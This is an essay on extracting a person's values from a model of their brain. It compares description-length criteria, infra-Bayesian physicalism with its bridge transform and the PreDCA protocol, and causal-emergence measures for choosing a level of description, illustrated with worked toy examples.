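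We could avoid this result by interpreting the animal over its whole life, including the years before the operation. The natural reading then makes most of its beliefs true and the recent ones errors. But this doesn't help with an animal born with crossed wires, and we would have to decide how much of the past counts. Ku's theory of reference may give a different answer, since it starts with sensory states that refer to their own occurrence.

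### Dependence on the programming language

The forager example shows on a small scale that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages, an object's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

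The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that translates and executes code written in another language. We can run any program from one language in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it. This adds only the interpreter's length, which is the same for every object and a small proportion of the total for long objects.

The theorem puts no useful limit on the size of the constant. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes many thousands of bits. The gap between the belief-desire model and the neuron-by-neuron model was 420 bits, and the gap between the forager's readings was a few bits at most. According to the tutorial on minimum description length, the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax when samples are small.

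Neth (2022) gives an example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. After a long run of zeros, we expect another zero, and in Python a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But the second sequence is simpler on a "gruesome" universal machine that has the switch from zeros to ones as one of its basic operations. Without a principled reason to prefer ordinary machines, we have no reason to expect a zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends Solomonoff prediction, grants that it is hard to agree on a formal definition of a natural machine.

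The defenders mainly argue that these disagreements disappear with more data. As *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) presents the reasoning, the language changes description lengths by at most a constant, so any advantage it gives a hypothesis is limited, and Bayesian updating will overcome it after a finite number of steps.

This argument works well against the Putnam-style model. Suppose a language has a five-bit instruction that prints the list of labels for all 1,024 situations. The Putnam-style total is then 15 bits, well below the belief-desire model's 180. But each further situation adds about 0.88 bits to the Putnam-style total and only about 0.04 bits to the belief-desire total, if the woman goes on making exceptions at the same rate. After about 200 more situations, the belief-desire model has the lower total again.

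The argument fails for the forager. The natural and reversed readings predict the same movements, so every new observation adds the same number of bits to both totals. If the reversed reading starts two bits shorter, it will still be two bits shorter after a million observations. Ku's approach is especially vulnerable to this problem because it assumes a complete causal model of the brain, so no further data could correct a bad choice of language.

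The 2011 treatise also suggests putting prior knowledge in front of the data. If we describe a brain together with everything else science has established, the whole description becomes very long, and the choice of machine has little effect on predictions. We could similarly require a single mapping rule for all human brains, so that its length counts once instead of billions of times. This would heavily penalize contrived lists, but it would not rule out reversing every label, which works as well for all brains as it does for one.

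Prior knowledge might help with reversed labels if it included what people write about their wants. The shortest description of a library and a brain together might use the same notion of wanting for both. It would then probably say that the woman who asks for an umbrella wants to stay dry. However, this relies on human ideas about human wants, much like the shared assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann think we need. We would also have to decide how to interpret the library.

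### Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with an approximation

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints an object, we would have to check that no shorter program prints it. Some shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell us which ones will eventually halt, so we may never know whether one of them would print the object.

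A commenter doubted that anyone could carry out some of the functions in Ku's code. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, which "could be replaced by some finite approximation". She thought the rest was computable, although the time it would take "may be super-duper exponentially exponential". She also reported that about 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones, had an automated test, and she expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor.

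The simplest finite approximation is to run every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps and record the shortest one that prints the object. The result is an upper limit on the true complexity, and it never rises as we allow more steps. But the ranking of two mappings can change. With one step limit, the shortest programs we find for them may have 70 and 75 bits, and with a higher limit we may find a 66-bit program for the second. If the two mappings attribute different values to the woman, the AI's view of what she wants depends on how long we let the search run.

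Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff prediction can't combine the reply about language with the reply about computability. Different versions of the uncomputable method agree in the end, but computable approximations to it do not always converge. So we must either give up the guarantee that the choice of language eventually stops mattering or accept a method that no person or AI could use.

Ku's proposal faces the same choice, though she could respond that she assumes unlimited computation and wants to define what an AI should approximate. She has written that a scaled-down AI would use heuristics and make its best guess from data about people, but needs an accurate concept of what it is approximating. An uncomputable definition would do no harm for that purpose. But the choice among mappings that make the same predictions would still depend on the language, since Neth's convergence results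 are about predictions.

### How much charity should count

The mapping, the algorithm and the corrections can all be measured in bits, but the other criteria on Ku's list, such as rationality and coherence, are not. Ku's post doesn't give weights for trading extra bits against a more rational or more coherent agent, and different weights can lead us to attribute different values to the brain.

In the belief-desire model, for example, the woman's four mornings without the umbrella were exceptions that took 40 bits to correct. We could instead add a special wish to get wet on those mornings to her utility function, or change the mapping so that her credence in rain was low on just those mornings. Each change also takes about 40 bits, so the total is 180 bits in all three cases. She acted against her own preferences in the first case and rationally throughout in the other two.

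Instrumental rationality therefore favours the special wish or the low credence, and so does ambition, because those explanations account for more of her behaviour through the decision algorithm. The requirement that the two routes always agree seems to rule out exceptions. But a friend who knew her would probably say that she forgot. The AI should remind her if she forgot, but leave her alone if she wanted to get wet.

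Suppose we add r bits for every irrational choice and, following the advice to keep the first part simple, w bits for every bit in the mapping and algorithm. Treating the mornings as lapses then adds roughly 4r + 140w to the basic total, and treating them as special wishes adds roughly 180w. The special wishes give the lower total if r is more than about ten times w. So whether the AI concludes that she forgot her umbrella depends on the ratio between two numbers that someone has to choose.

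Ku's proposal has some protection against odd wishes, because it identifies a person's values with the utilities they would arrive at by deciding better, rather than with their present utilities. If the woman wouldn't endorse a wish to get wet on those four mornings, that wish may later be removed. But the woman's standards for endorsing wishes come from the same decision algorithm, so the weights will already have influenced them.

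We might express charity in bits by treating it as a prior probability, which would make its weight a factual matter. If one agent in a thousand chooses against its own preferences at a given rate, we could add about ten bits for an agent that does. But to estimate that frequency, we would first have to interpret many agents and find out when they choose against their preferences, which is what we wanted the weight for.

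*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a broader concern about proposals that start with a mathematical model of a human brain. In ordinary science, we simplify a model and then check whether it still makes useful predictions. But if we use the model to determine what is right, any simplifying assumption becomes in effect an assumption about ethics. Its example is deciding which aspects of a person's bodily existence matter to their ethical decisions. The ratio between r and w looks like a technical setting, but it could also be an ethical assumption, because it can change what an AI takes someone to value.

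### Whether the simplest algorithm is the true one

Even if we agreed on a language and a set of weights, the simplest algorithm might not be the one the brain uses. Suppose we describe the woman as someone who just likes to carry an umbrella under a grey sky. The mapping takes 40 bits, the algorithm 20, and six exceptions 60, for a total of 120 bits, compared with 180 for the belief-desire model. An AI that accepted this description might hand her an umbrella on a dry grey day and do nothing to keep her dry in a sudden shower.

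Ku's requirement to compress the brain's causal workings, not just behaviour, partly answers this. In the full causal model, we can raise the woman's credence in rain while the sky stays blue, or lower it while the sky is grey. If she weighs the chance of rain, she will respond to these changes, and the explanation that she simply likes umbrellas will get many of the new cases wrong. That explanation will soon need more bits for exceptions than it saves on the mapping and algorithm.

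This reply assumes that there is a fact about how the woman decides and that simplicity helps us find it. Scientists usually treat simplicity as evidence in this way. If two hypotheses fit the data so far, they start with the simpler one and expect new data to correct them if they are wrong. But Ku defines a brain's decision algorithm as the one that best satisfies her criteria, so the best-scoring algorithm can't turn out to be the wrong one.

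Ku can therefore reject the objection that the simplest algorithm might not be the true one, but she has to defend the definition. One commenter on the 2021 post questioned it by imagining Laplace's demon, a being with perfect knowledge of a person's brain. The demon could use the laws of physics to predict which button the person would press, without needing to consider their beliefs or wants. The commenter asked for whom beliefs and wants give a better explanation, if that is why they count as real.

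In an earlier reply, Ku said that she is a functionalist or reductionist, and that physical states really are beliefs or desires when they play the right role. She could add that a program's length doesn't depend on how clever its reader is, so the belief-desire model takes 180 bits whether or not the demon needs it. But the length does depend on the language the program is written in, so the commenter's question becomes which language to use.

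The commenter answered that he would want to tell the demon to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or a want. This amounts to counting bits in a language whose basic words include the person's own concepts of believing and wanting. That seems sensible, and it might give the natural reading of a human being an advantage over the reversed one. But the AI would have to identify those concepts in the person's brain before it had a language for interpreting it.

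## Testing whether a program is running by varying its output

Ku's criteria rank the algorithms that might describe a given brain. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel instead start from a program and test whether the universe is running it. They developed the test for a theoretical agent that has no fixed boundary with its environment and so has to find its own source code in its model of the physical world.

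In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave Filan an informal version of the test, in which the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a calculator is multiplying 7 by 9. If the product were 64 instead of 63, the display would show 64, so the multiplication is running. If nothing ever works out the product of two particular enormous numbers, the world would look the same whatever the answer was, so that multiplication is not running.

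Chalmers's strong conditionals describe what a system would do if it were in other physical states. Kosoy and Appel vary the program's output instead, and need no rule that pairs physical states with the program's states. But 7 × 9 could not have been 64, so they have to explain what it means to suppose that it was.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel begin with two sets, Γ and Φ. Each member of Γ assigns an output to every program, so one member gives 63 for 7 × 9 and another gives 64. Each member of Φ is a way the physical world could be, and different hypotheses may describe it in different terms, such as tennis balls or atoms. A hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about the programs' outputs and the physical world, so it can include the belief that a calculator will display whatever 7 × 9 turns out to be.

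Θ is a set of probability distributions over pairs from Γ and Φ. Someone who has no idea how a coin is weighted might likewise allow every probability of heads from 0 to 1 instead of settling on one half. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. An agent with such beliefs judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. Kosoy calls the general approach infra-Bayesianism, and she designed it for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world. For technical reasons, Θ also contains every smaller version of its distributions, with total weight below 1.

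The *bridge transform*, Br(Θ), adds a third item, α, which is the set of members of Γ that the physical world leaves open. If every member of α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the world is running that multiplication, and if some give 63 and others 64, it is not. A weighting θ of triples (y, α, x), where y is the true assignment of outputs and x the physical state, belongs to Br(Θ) on two conditions:

- θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
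- For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id) θ ∈ Θ. Here s × id replaces y with s(y) and leaves α and x alone, χ deletes the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and pr drops α from the rest.

If we hold the physical state fixed and change the outputs that physics leaves open, the result is still a possibility that the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel say this intuition didn't originally motivate the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties.

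Suppose a program computes whether the woman takes her umbrella on a particular grey morning, and we describe the physical world only by whether the umbrella is still in its stand. She sometimes forgets it and her sister sometimes borrows it, so the hypothesis gives these invented probabilities:

| Program's output | Umbrella gone | Umbrella still there |
|---|---|---|
| take | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| leave | 0.2 | 0.8 |
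| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

We start with no idea which output is correct. If it is "take", the umbrella is gone with probability 0.9. We can count part of that 0.9 as cases where the program isn't running only if the umbrella could still be gone after we changed the output to "leave", and the hypothesis allows this for at most 0.2. The same argument gives at most 0.1 for the case where the umbrella is still there, so the program fails to run with probability at most 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, this maximum is one minus the total variation distance between the outcome distributions under the two outputs, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

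### Why ordinary probabilities make every program run

In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy wrote that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses the transform degenerates and "more or less, all programs are always running". She explained that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

Suppose nothing in the physical world depends on a program, and we give its two outputs a probability of one half each. The definition counts the program as not running only if we can move the cases with output 0 to output 1. Output 1 would then have a total probability of 1, but our single distribution gives it only one half. The same thing happens with every case we try to move, so the transform counts the program as running. With Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis includes a distribution that gives output 1 all the probability, so the move is allowed.

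Putnam reached a similar conclusion by choosing a mapping after the fact. In the Bayesian case, the problem arises without anyone choosing a mapping, because a definite opinion about the program's output rules out the alternatives the test needs.

Knightian uncertainty doesn't fully solve Putnam's problem. We could hypothesize that the rock in the sun would have been a degree warmer if the walker's program had output "leave". Once we know that the program outputs "take", this hypothesis predicts exactly the same temperatures as ordinary physics, so no thermometer can refute it. Kosoy told Filan that her starting assumptions allow any link between programs and physics but favor simple hypotheses. The rock's link takes extra bits to describe, so this preference counts against it. But the test then depends on a measure of simplicity, and therefore on a programming language, much as Ku's does.

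Kosoy and Appel raise a related doubt. If a hypothesis asserts a fact about programs, the transform treats that fact as present in the physical world, even though the hypothesis is only an agent's belief. They suggest that the belief is itself a physical record of the fact, so there may still be an objective answer. They leave a formal treatment for later.

The test also reveals little about how a program works. If one program's output is a function of another's according to the hypothesis, then the first is running whenever the second is. The woman's algorithm and its reversed version always give the same output, so they pass or fail together, and extracting her values requires a further step.

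### Scoring utility functions

Kosoy and Appel rate a program by how hard it is to beat. In terms of utility, their score for a program G and a utility function U is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)],

where G* is the policy that G carries out and π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline. If one random policy in 1,000 does at least as well as G by the standard of U, the score is about 10 bits.

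The forager has four possible policies: follow its sensor, do the opposite, always go left, or always go right. Suppose food is equally likely on either side, the sensor is accurate, and d is 1, so the animal follows the sensor.

| Utility function | Policies that do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| reaching food is good | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |
| avoiding food is good | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| nothing matters | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |

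The score thus separates the natural reading from the reversed one, which the criteria on Ku's list could not do. Under the reversed reading, the animal tries to avoid food and always fails, and trying does not raise the score. But the result depends on assuming that the sensor is accurate. If we assumed it always pointed away from food, the scores would be reversed. If a surgeon crossed the sensor's wires and we counted the wires as part of the program, the animal would appear to want to avoid food.

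Kosoy subtracts the utility function's Kolmogorov complexity, K(U), from its score, because we can always invent a function that gets a high score by rewarding exactly what the agent did. Equivalently, the probability that G has the utility function U is proportional to 2^(−K(U)) divided by the probability in the formula above.

Suppose Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a large basket. The basket holds 16 kinds of food in equal amounts, and 4 of the kinds are red.

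| What Alice wants | Chance that four random picks do as well | Score | Bits to state it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly this list, in order | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 21 | −5 |
| red things | 1 in 256 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| nothing in particular | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

"Red things" is 256 times as probable as the list. Each further red pick adds 2 bits to the score of "red things" without making its description longer, while the list gains 4 bits but takes 4 more bits to write down.

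But Alice's picks come from her brain, and a program of finite length might reproduce them all. We can define a utility function that rewards doing whatever that program does. If the program is 1,000 bits long, this utility function overtakes "red things" after about 500 picks, because it gains 4 bits with every pick and never gets longer. We would then conclude that Alice wants to behave exactly as she does, which is one of the degenerate answers Armstrong and Mindermann warned about.

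The remedy is to draw the rival policies from a baseline that favours simple ones, as Kosoy and Appel recommend. A policy with a 1,000-bit program then has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its score can't go much above 1,000 bits, and the absurd utility function has no overall advantage.

The penalty for complexity may also remove too much. People's behaviour probably serves a crude goal, such as certain pleasant chemical states in the brain, about as well as it serves whatever they would value on reflection. The crude goal is simpler, so it receives a smaller penalty, and an AI that adopted it might keep the woman drugged and dry in bed. Ku's proposal is less exposed to this problem because it appeals to better decisions. Kosoy also suspects that the utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous for imperfect agents, including all humans, though she thinks the ambiguity may be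 harmless.

### Finding the user

Ku assumes that someone has already identified the brains. Kosoy's protocol, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), also has to find the person, because the bridge transform shows only that a program is running somewhere in the universe.

A *precursor* of the AI is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy. The engineer who pressed the start button is one, but so are her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and perhaps distant aliens, who could have invaded. The AI then classifies the precursors, perhaps by looking for agents whose actions affect it almost at once, whose scores fall in the human range, and who fit a rough model of human cognition. Finally, it infers the user's utility function and acts on it. It considers the user only as she was before the AI started, so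 it can't make its task easier by changing what she wants.

The classification is also meant to handle the case where the AI comes to believe that it lives in a simulation built by someone who wants to manipulate it. The simulator in such a hypothesis is also a precursor, and Kosoy would have the AI discard any hypothesis that contains a hostile precursor.

The definition of a precursor doesn't cover hypotheses that already imply that the engineer starts the AI. Supposing that she doesn't start it contradicts such a hypothesis and leaves nothing to evaluate, which is the same problem as with 2 + 2. Kosoy proposed using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open. She also admitted that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), renames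 the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and describes it as hypothesized.

### The monotonicity requirement

Values in this theory concern only which programs run and what they output. A paperclip maximizer would want the universe to run a simulation of physics that contains many paperclips, and would not care whether the paperclips were also made of metal. Kosoy accepts this consequence, and told Filan that one can find it objectionable or liberating. The theory can't express the woman's preference if she wants an actual walk in the rain and not a simulated one.

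The original version imposes a stranger limit, the *monotonicity requirement*, under which running more programs can never increase the agent's loss. Kosoy called this the version's most controversial part. The limit arises because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. In the umbrella example, the chance that the program was idle could be anything from 0 to 0.3, because a finer description of the world, one that included the woman's neurons, might show that it was running. An agent that plans for the worst case must therefore assume that any program it would like to prevent is running anyway.

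Kosoy illustrated the requirement with an agent that cares only about whether it is in a red room or a green room. Under the requirement, the agent's worst outcome is to experience neither room, and its best is for different copies of it to experience both, however much it hates green. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never make an outcome worse.

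People don't have values like this. Most of us can imagine lives worse than death, and would rather that certain kinds of suffering never happened. A method that searched only among monotone utility functions would have to attribute the wrong values to anyone who felt this way. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, and we may need a separate theory for agents like us.
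- The formalism may simply be wrong.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death may reflect beliefs about what comes after it.
- We may have to accept the odd consequences.

They also argued that an AI using a monotone version of its user's values would probably do nearly as well as the user could hope. It would mainly make mistakes when choosing between the destruction of everything and something worse, and a great deal must already have failed before it faced that choice. This makes the likely results less worrying, but a proposal for extracting values should at least be able to represent those values.

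In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a reformulation without the requirement, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. The reformulation keeps only those members of Br(Θ) in which physics determines as little as possible about programs, and builds a new set from them. In the umbrella example, the chance that the program is idle becomes exactly 0.3. An agent can now believe that a program isn't running, and can want it not to run.

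Under the original transform, learning more could only narrow the possibilities, but this version loses that property. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state, and a program has two possible outputs about which we know nothing. The new transform implies that the program isn't running. If we then learn that its output is 1, the transform implies that it is running, although the physical world hasn't changed. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in their first post and expected it to interfere with learning.

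### Untested on real systems

The theory most needs to give common-sense answers about real, untidy systems, and nobody has shown that it does. The proofs cover finite sets of programs and physical states, and the examples are games, cellular automata and single programs. To apply the test to the woman, we would need a hypothesis that links her physical brain to a program, and many programs would fit her behaviour. PreDCA would choose the one that scores best after the penalty for complexity, but we can't yet check whether that program would be recognizably her.

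When a group of researchers proposed an empirical project, Kosoy told them that demonstrations outside toy settings would probably take many people many years. She described the formula for inferring utility functions as her best guess after thinking about it briefly, and wanted theorems showing that it behaves as intended. One theorem would show that observing a capable agent for long enough reveals its utility function almost unambiguously. Another would show that a second agent with better information could then use that function to serve the first agent better than the first agent could serve itself.

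## The level of description at which a decision algorithm is found

The forager keeps its belief in one part, b, and its attitude to food in another, d, but a person's wish to stay dry is unlikely to be stored in a single cell. Before we can attribute a decision algorithm to a human brain, we have to decide how finely to divide the brain's states, and a poor division may leave out the preferences we are looking for.

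### Marr's levels and levels of grain

Neuroscientists often use the word "level" in a sense that comes from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, summarize their scheme as three kinds of question:

- At the computational level, we ask what problem a system is solving.
- At the algorithmic level, we ask what steps it takes and what it does to its internal representations.
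- At the implementation level, we ask how its physical parts carry out those steps.

In long addition, the problem is to find a sum, the algorithm is to add each column and carry, and the implementation is a pencil and a hand.

Levels of grain, unlike Marr's levels, are finer or coarser ways of dividing a system's states, for example into the states of molecules, neurons, populations of neurons, or beliefs. Marr's questions apply at every grain. We can ask what a single neuron computes, by what steps, and through which molecules, and we can ask the same kinds of questions about a whole person. So if we place a decision algorithm at Marr's algorithmic level, we still don't know whether its variables are cells or beliefs. Grain isn't the only issue, because the two readings of the forager divide the animal's states identically but differ at Marr's computational level. On one, the animal is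 solving the problem of reaching food, and on the other, the problem of avoiding it.

### A second biscuit

Suppose a man has eaten one biscuit and reaches for the last one on the plate, which he had half meant to leave for his nephew. We can describe this at four levels of detail, using simplified, invented descriptions.

| Grain | What happens |
|---|---|
| Molecules | Ions pass through channels in cell membranes, and transmitter molecules cross the gaps between cells. |
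| Neurons | Some cells fire faster when he sees the plate, others when he thinks of his nephew, and cells that drive his arm begin to fire. |
| Populations | Activity in one large group of cells rises with the pull of the biscuit, activity in another rises with his reluctance, and the first outweighs the second. |
| Beliefs and wants | He believes that one biscuit is left. He would like to eat it and would also like to save it, and he wants the first a little more. |

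When a man reaches for a biscuit, a molecular description of his brain has no variable for the biscuit. The same kinds of ion movement would occur if he were ducking to avoid a ball. At the level of neurons, some cells respond to biscuits, but the effect of any one cell depends on thousands of others, and changing one cell would rarely change what he does.

Something that works like a preference first appears at the level of neuron populations. If we raised the activity of the first group, he would take the biscuit here, and he would probably also open a tin at home or buy a biscuit in a café. But that activity might equally be a wish to please his sister, who baked the biscuit. To specify what the preference is for, we have to describe his beliefs and wants, and that description leaves out how his arm moved and why his hand shook.

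### Compact descriptions with some error

One way to choose a level of description is to accept some mistakes in return for a much shorter description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* supports this approach. It describes the *physical stance*, in which we predict what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. We seldom take this stance towards a computer because it has too many critical variables, but we need it to predict malfunctions. Ku's criteria draw on Dennett's alternative, the *intentional stance*, in which we treat the object as a rational agent. "He'll take the last one if nobody is watching" is a short prediction about the man, and it will often be right.

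Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two opinions about such descriptions. Realists think having a belief is an objective internal matter, like having a virus, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett tests the second opinion by imagining Martians who predict all our movements without ever treating us as believers. If we count as believers only for observers who share our limitations, then whether we have beliefs depends on who is observing us. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective, the patterns in our behaviour that one can describe only from the intentional stance.

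*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that a chemical explanation of an animal's movement would not group it with the other things the animal does because it wants food and thinks they will get it food. A man might reach for a plate, open a tin or politely ask his sister a question, all to get food, but these actions have little chemistry in common.

Some short descriptions pick out things that are not worth believing in. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares a centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. Both are well-defined points, but only the first is useful to science. He also accepts that a useful pattern can coexist with noise, and asks whether we would prefer an extremely compact description with a lot of noise or a longer one with less. On his view, there are facts about how well each attribution of beliefs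 predicts behaviour, but no further fact about which beliefs the person really has.

This choice matters for the man with the biscuit. Suppose "he takes any biscuit he sees" is right eight times out of ten, and a longer description that includes his concern for his nephew is right nine times. If we penalize length heavily, we choose the shorter description and treat the effect of that concern as noise. The same problem arises with Ku's criteria, where we must decide how to weigh bits against exceptions.

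*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) warns that concepts such as belief are meaningful only in approximate theories, and that they break down if we demand a definition that applies in arbitrary states of the world. This is a difficulty for Ku's approach, which considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs. Some inputs, such as a pattern of signals that no eye could send, would be so strange that the question of what the person wants might have no sensible answer, and a description's good score on them would be no reason to prefer it.

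### The grain with the most effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks a coarse description should do more than compress. Jansma and Hoel (2025) write in *Engineering Emergence* that a description that only compresses would be useful merely for "an observer's convenience". Hoel looks for the level of description at which causes have the most reliable and distinctive effects. He introduced this theory, *causal emergence*, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013.

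Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures a grain by its *effective information*. We set the system to each of its n states equally often and record the probabilities of the next state. If Pᵢ is the distribution of next states after we set state i, and E is the average of these distributions, then

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Pᵢ ‖ E).

Here D(P ‖ E) is the sum of P log₂(P/E) over the possible next states. It measures in bits how much P differs from E, so a state scores highly if setting it leads to an unusual distribution of next states.

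One of Hoel's examples has four states with these transition probabilities:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average distribution E gives each state 1/4. States 1, 2 and 3 each contribute log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and state 4 contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The effective information is therefore (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, about 0.81 bits.

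Now we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one. The coarser system has two states, and each always leads to itself. E gives each state 1/2, and each contributes 1 bit, so the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarse description is better than the detailed one by 0.19 bits.

Hoel compares merging states to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer different signals but transmits each one reliably. But merging lowers the maximum effective information, because there are fewer states. A light switch that controls a bulb has 1 bit of effective information, while a dial with 256 settings, each giving its own brightness, has 8. A coarser description has more effective information than a finer one only if the gain from reliability exceeds the loss from having fewer states.

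A coarser description can have more effective information than a detailed one even without noise. Hoel describes a network of six AND gates that has no randomness but in which many states lead to the same next state. Its effective information is 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits at the best coarser grain. However, if every detailed state leads to exactly one state and no two lead to the same one, no coarser grain can have more effective information. Hoel left open whether physics is like this at the most fundamental level. If it is, and someone applied his measure to a complete physical model of the kind Ku assumes, they would have to stay at the level of particles, where there are no preferences.

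### A wish that disappears when we look less often

Eberhardt and Lee, in *Causal Emergence* (2022), object that the measure can merge states with quite different effects. They compare this to the old medical variable "total cholesterol", which combines two kinds of lipid. If these have opposite effects on the heart, we can't say what raising total cholesterol does until we know how much of each we are adding. Hoel's method fixes the proportions by giving every merged state equal weight, which they consider ad hoc.

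They also show that the best grain can depend on the interval between observations. An invented example shows both problems. Suppose the man can be in one of three states after his first biscuit: wanting to eat another (A), wanting to save it for his nephew (B), or not thinking about biscuits (C). His states change from minute to minute as follows:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
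| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effective information is about 1.02 bits with three states and 1 bit if we merge A and B, wanting to eat the biscuit and wanting to save it, so we should keep them separate. If we look only every two minutes, A leads to A with probability 0.86 and B leads to A with probability 0.70. The effective information of the three states falls to 0.94 bits, while the merged version still has 1 bit, so we should now merge A and B, although nothing about the man has changed. An AI using the merged description would know that he was thinking about biscuits but not whether to offer him one.

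*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory in two ways that help here. First, the new score is *determinism* (how certain each state's effect is) plus *specificity* (how little the effects of different states overlap), minus 1. This equals the old score, effective information, divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, so a description no longer scores higher just for having many states. Second, the theory no longer selects a single best description. The analysis starts with the most detailed description and credits each coarser one with whatever it adds to the score.

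In the example, the three states score 0.64 with one-minute intervals, and merging A and B adds 0.36. With two-minute intervals, the figures are 0.59 and 0.41. Both the three-state description and the merged one now count whichever interval we use, and the difference between eating and saving is preserved.

The revised measure also detects emergence in cases the old one missed. If a system of eight states moves at random within one of two groups of four, its effective information is 1 bit both before and after we merge each group into a single state, so the old theory found no emergence. Hoel still recommends setting every state equally often, but he reports that gains can also appear under other assumptions. He plays down the case of perfectly one-to-one causes because he expects it to arise, if at all, only in a closed model of the whole universe, whereas someone can intervene on a brain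 from outside the model.

Hoel's 2025 theory followed a single path from fine to coarse descriptions. Jansma and Hoel extended it to every possible grouping of states. A system with only eight states has 4,140 groupings. In a system with five states, two of them forming a cycle, only five of the 52 groupings contributed anything, and the largest contribution came from the grouping we would choose by eye. Their largest systems had 40 states, and they assumed that every transition probability was known. Someone with Ku's unlimited computation could analyze much larger systems.

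However, that person would get a list of contributing grains and still have to find the one that contains preferences. The grain that contributes most to a brain's workings might distinguish being asleep from being awake. Jansma and Hoel suggest that human freedom requires the psychological scale to be one of the contributors, but they haven't measured this in a brain. The score also stays the same if we rename the states, so it can't help with the reversed reading of the forager.

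### Choosing a grain for a purpose

We could also let the interpreter's purpose determine the level of description. A pharmacologist testing an appetite drug needs to know about molecules, the man's sister needs to know whether to bake more biscuits, and neither has the wrong description. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* finds a more extreme version of this view in much of Dennett's writing, that nothing restricts how we look at an animal or which concepts we apply to it. It recommends the argument about patterns instead.

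Purposes affect the formal theories too. The survey *Emergence* (2025) points out that Hoel's original theory can't be applied without a strategy for grouping states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires a usable grouping to pass two tests. The coarse description must reproduce how the system changes, and each coarse state must be a good enough stand-in for the detailed states it summarizes. Merging A and B passes the first test perfectly, since the merged state always leads to itself. Whether it passes the second depends on what the stand-in is for. It might be good enough for a researcher studying attention, but not for an AI that has to decide what to do with the biscuit.

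This suggests that, when extracting values, we should treat two states as distinct whenever the man would need different help in each. The rule is sensible, but to apply it we need to know which differences matter to him, and that is part of what we hoped to learn by choosing a level of description.

### A microprocessor examined like a brain

Jonas and Kording tested whether complete fine-grained data would lead neuroscientists to the right coarse description. They used the processor of the Atari video game system, for which engineers already know that description. A team had photographed its circuits and built a simulation accurate to each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), treated each game as a behaviour, and then applied standard methods from neuroscience.

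- **Wiring.** An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections found several "types" of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type.
- **Damage.** Disabling 1,565 of the transistors, one at a time, had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, as if there were a Donkey Kong transistor, but in fact these transistors do small general jobs such as helping to add.
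- **Tuning.** A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it.
- **Regional activity.** Average activity in parts of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain. These were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A statistical method detected that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results build up. It missed some influences in the other direction.
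- **Shared patterns.** Reducing all the activity to six components revealed the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory.

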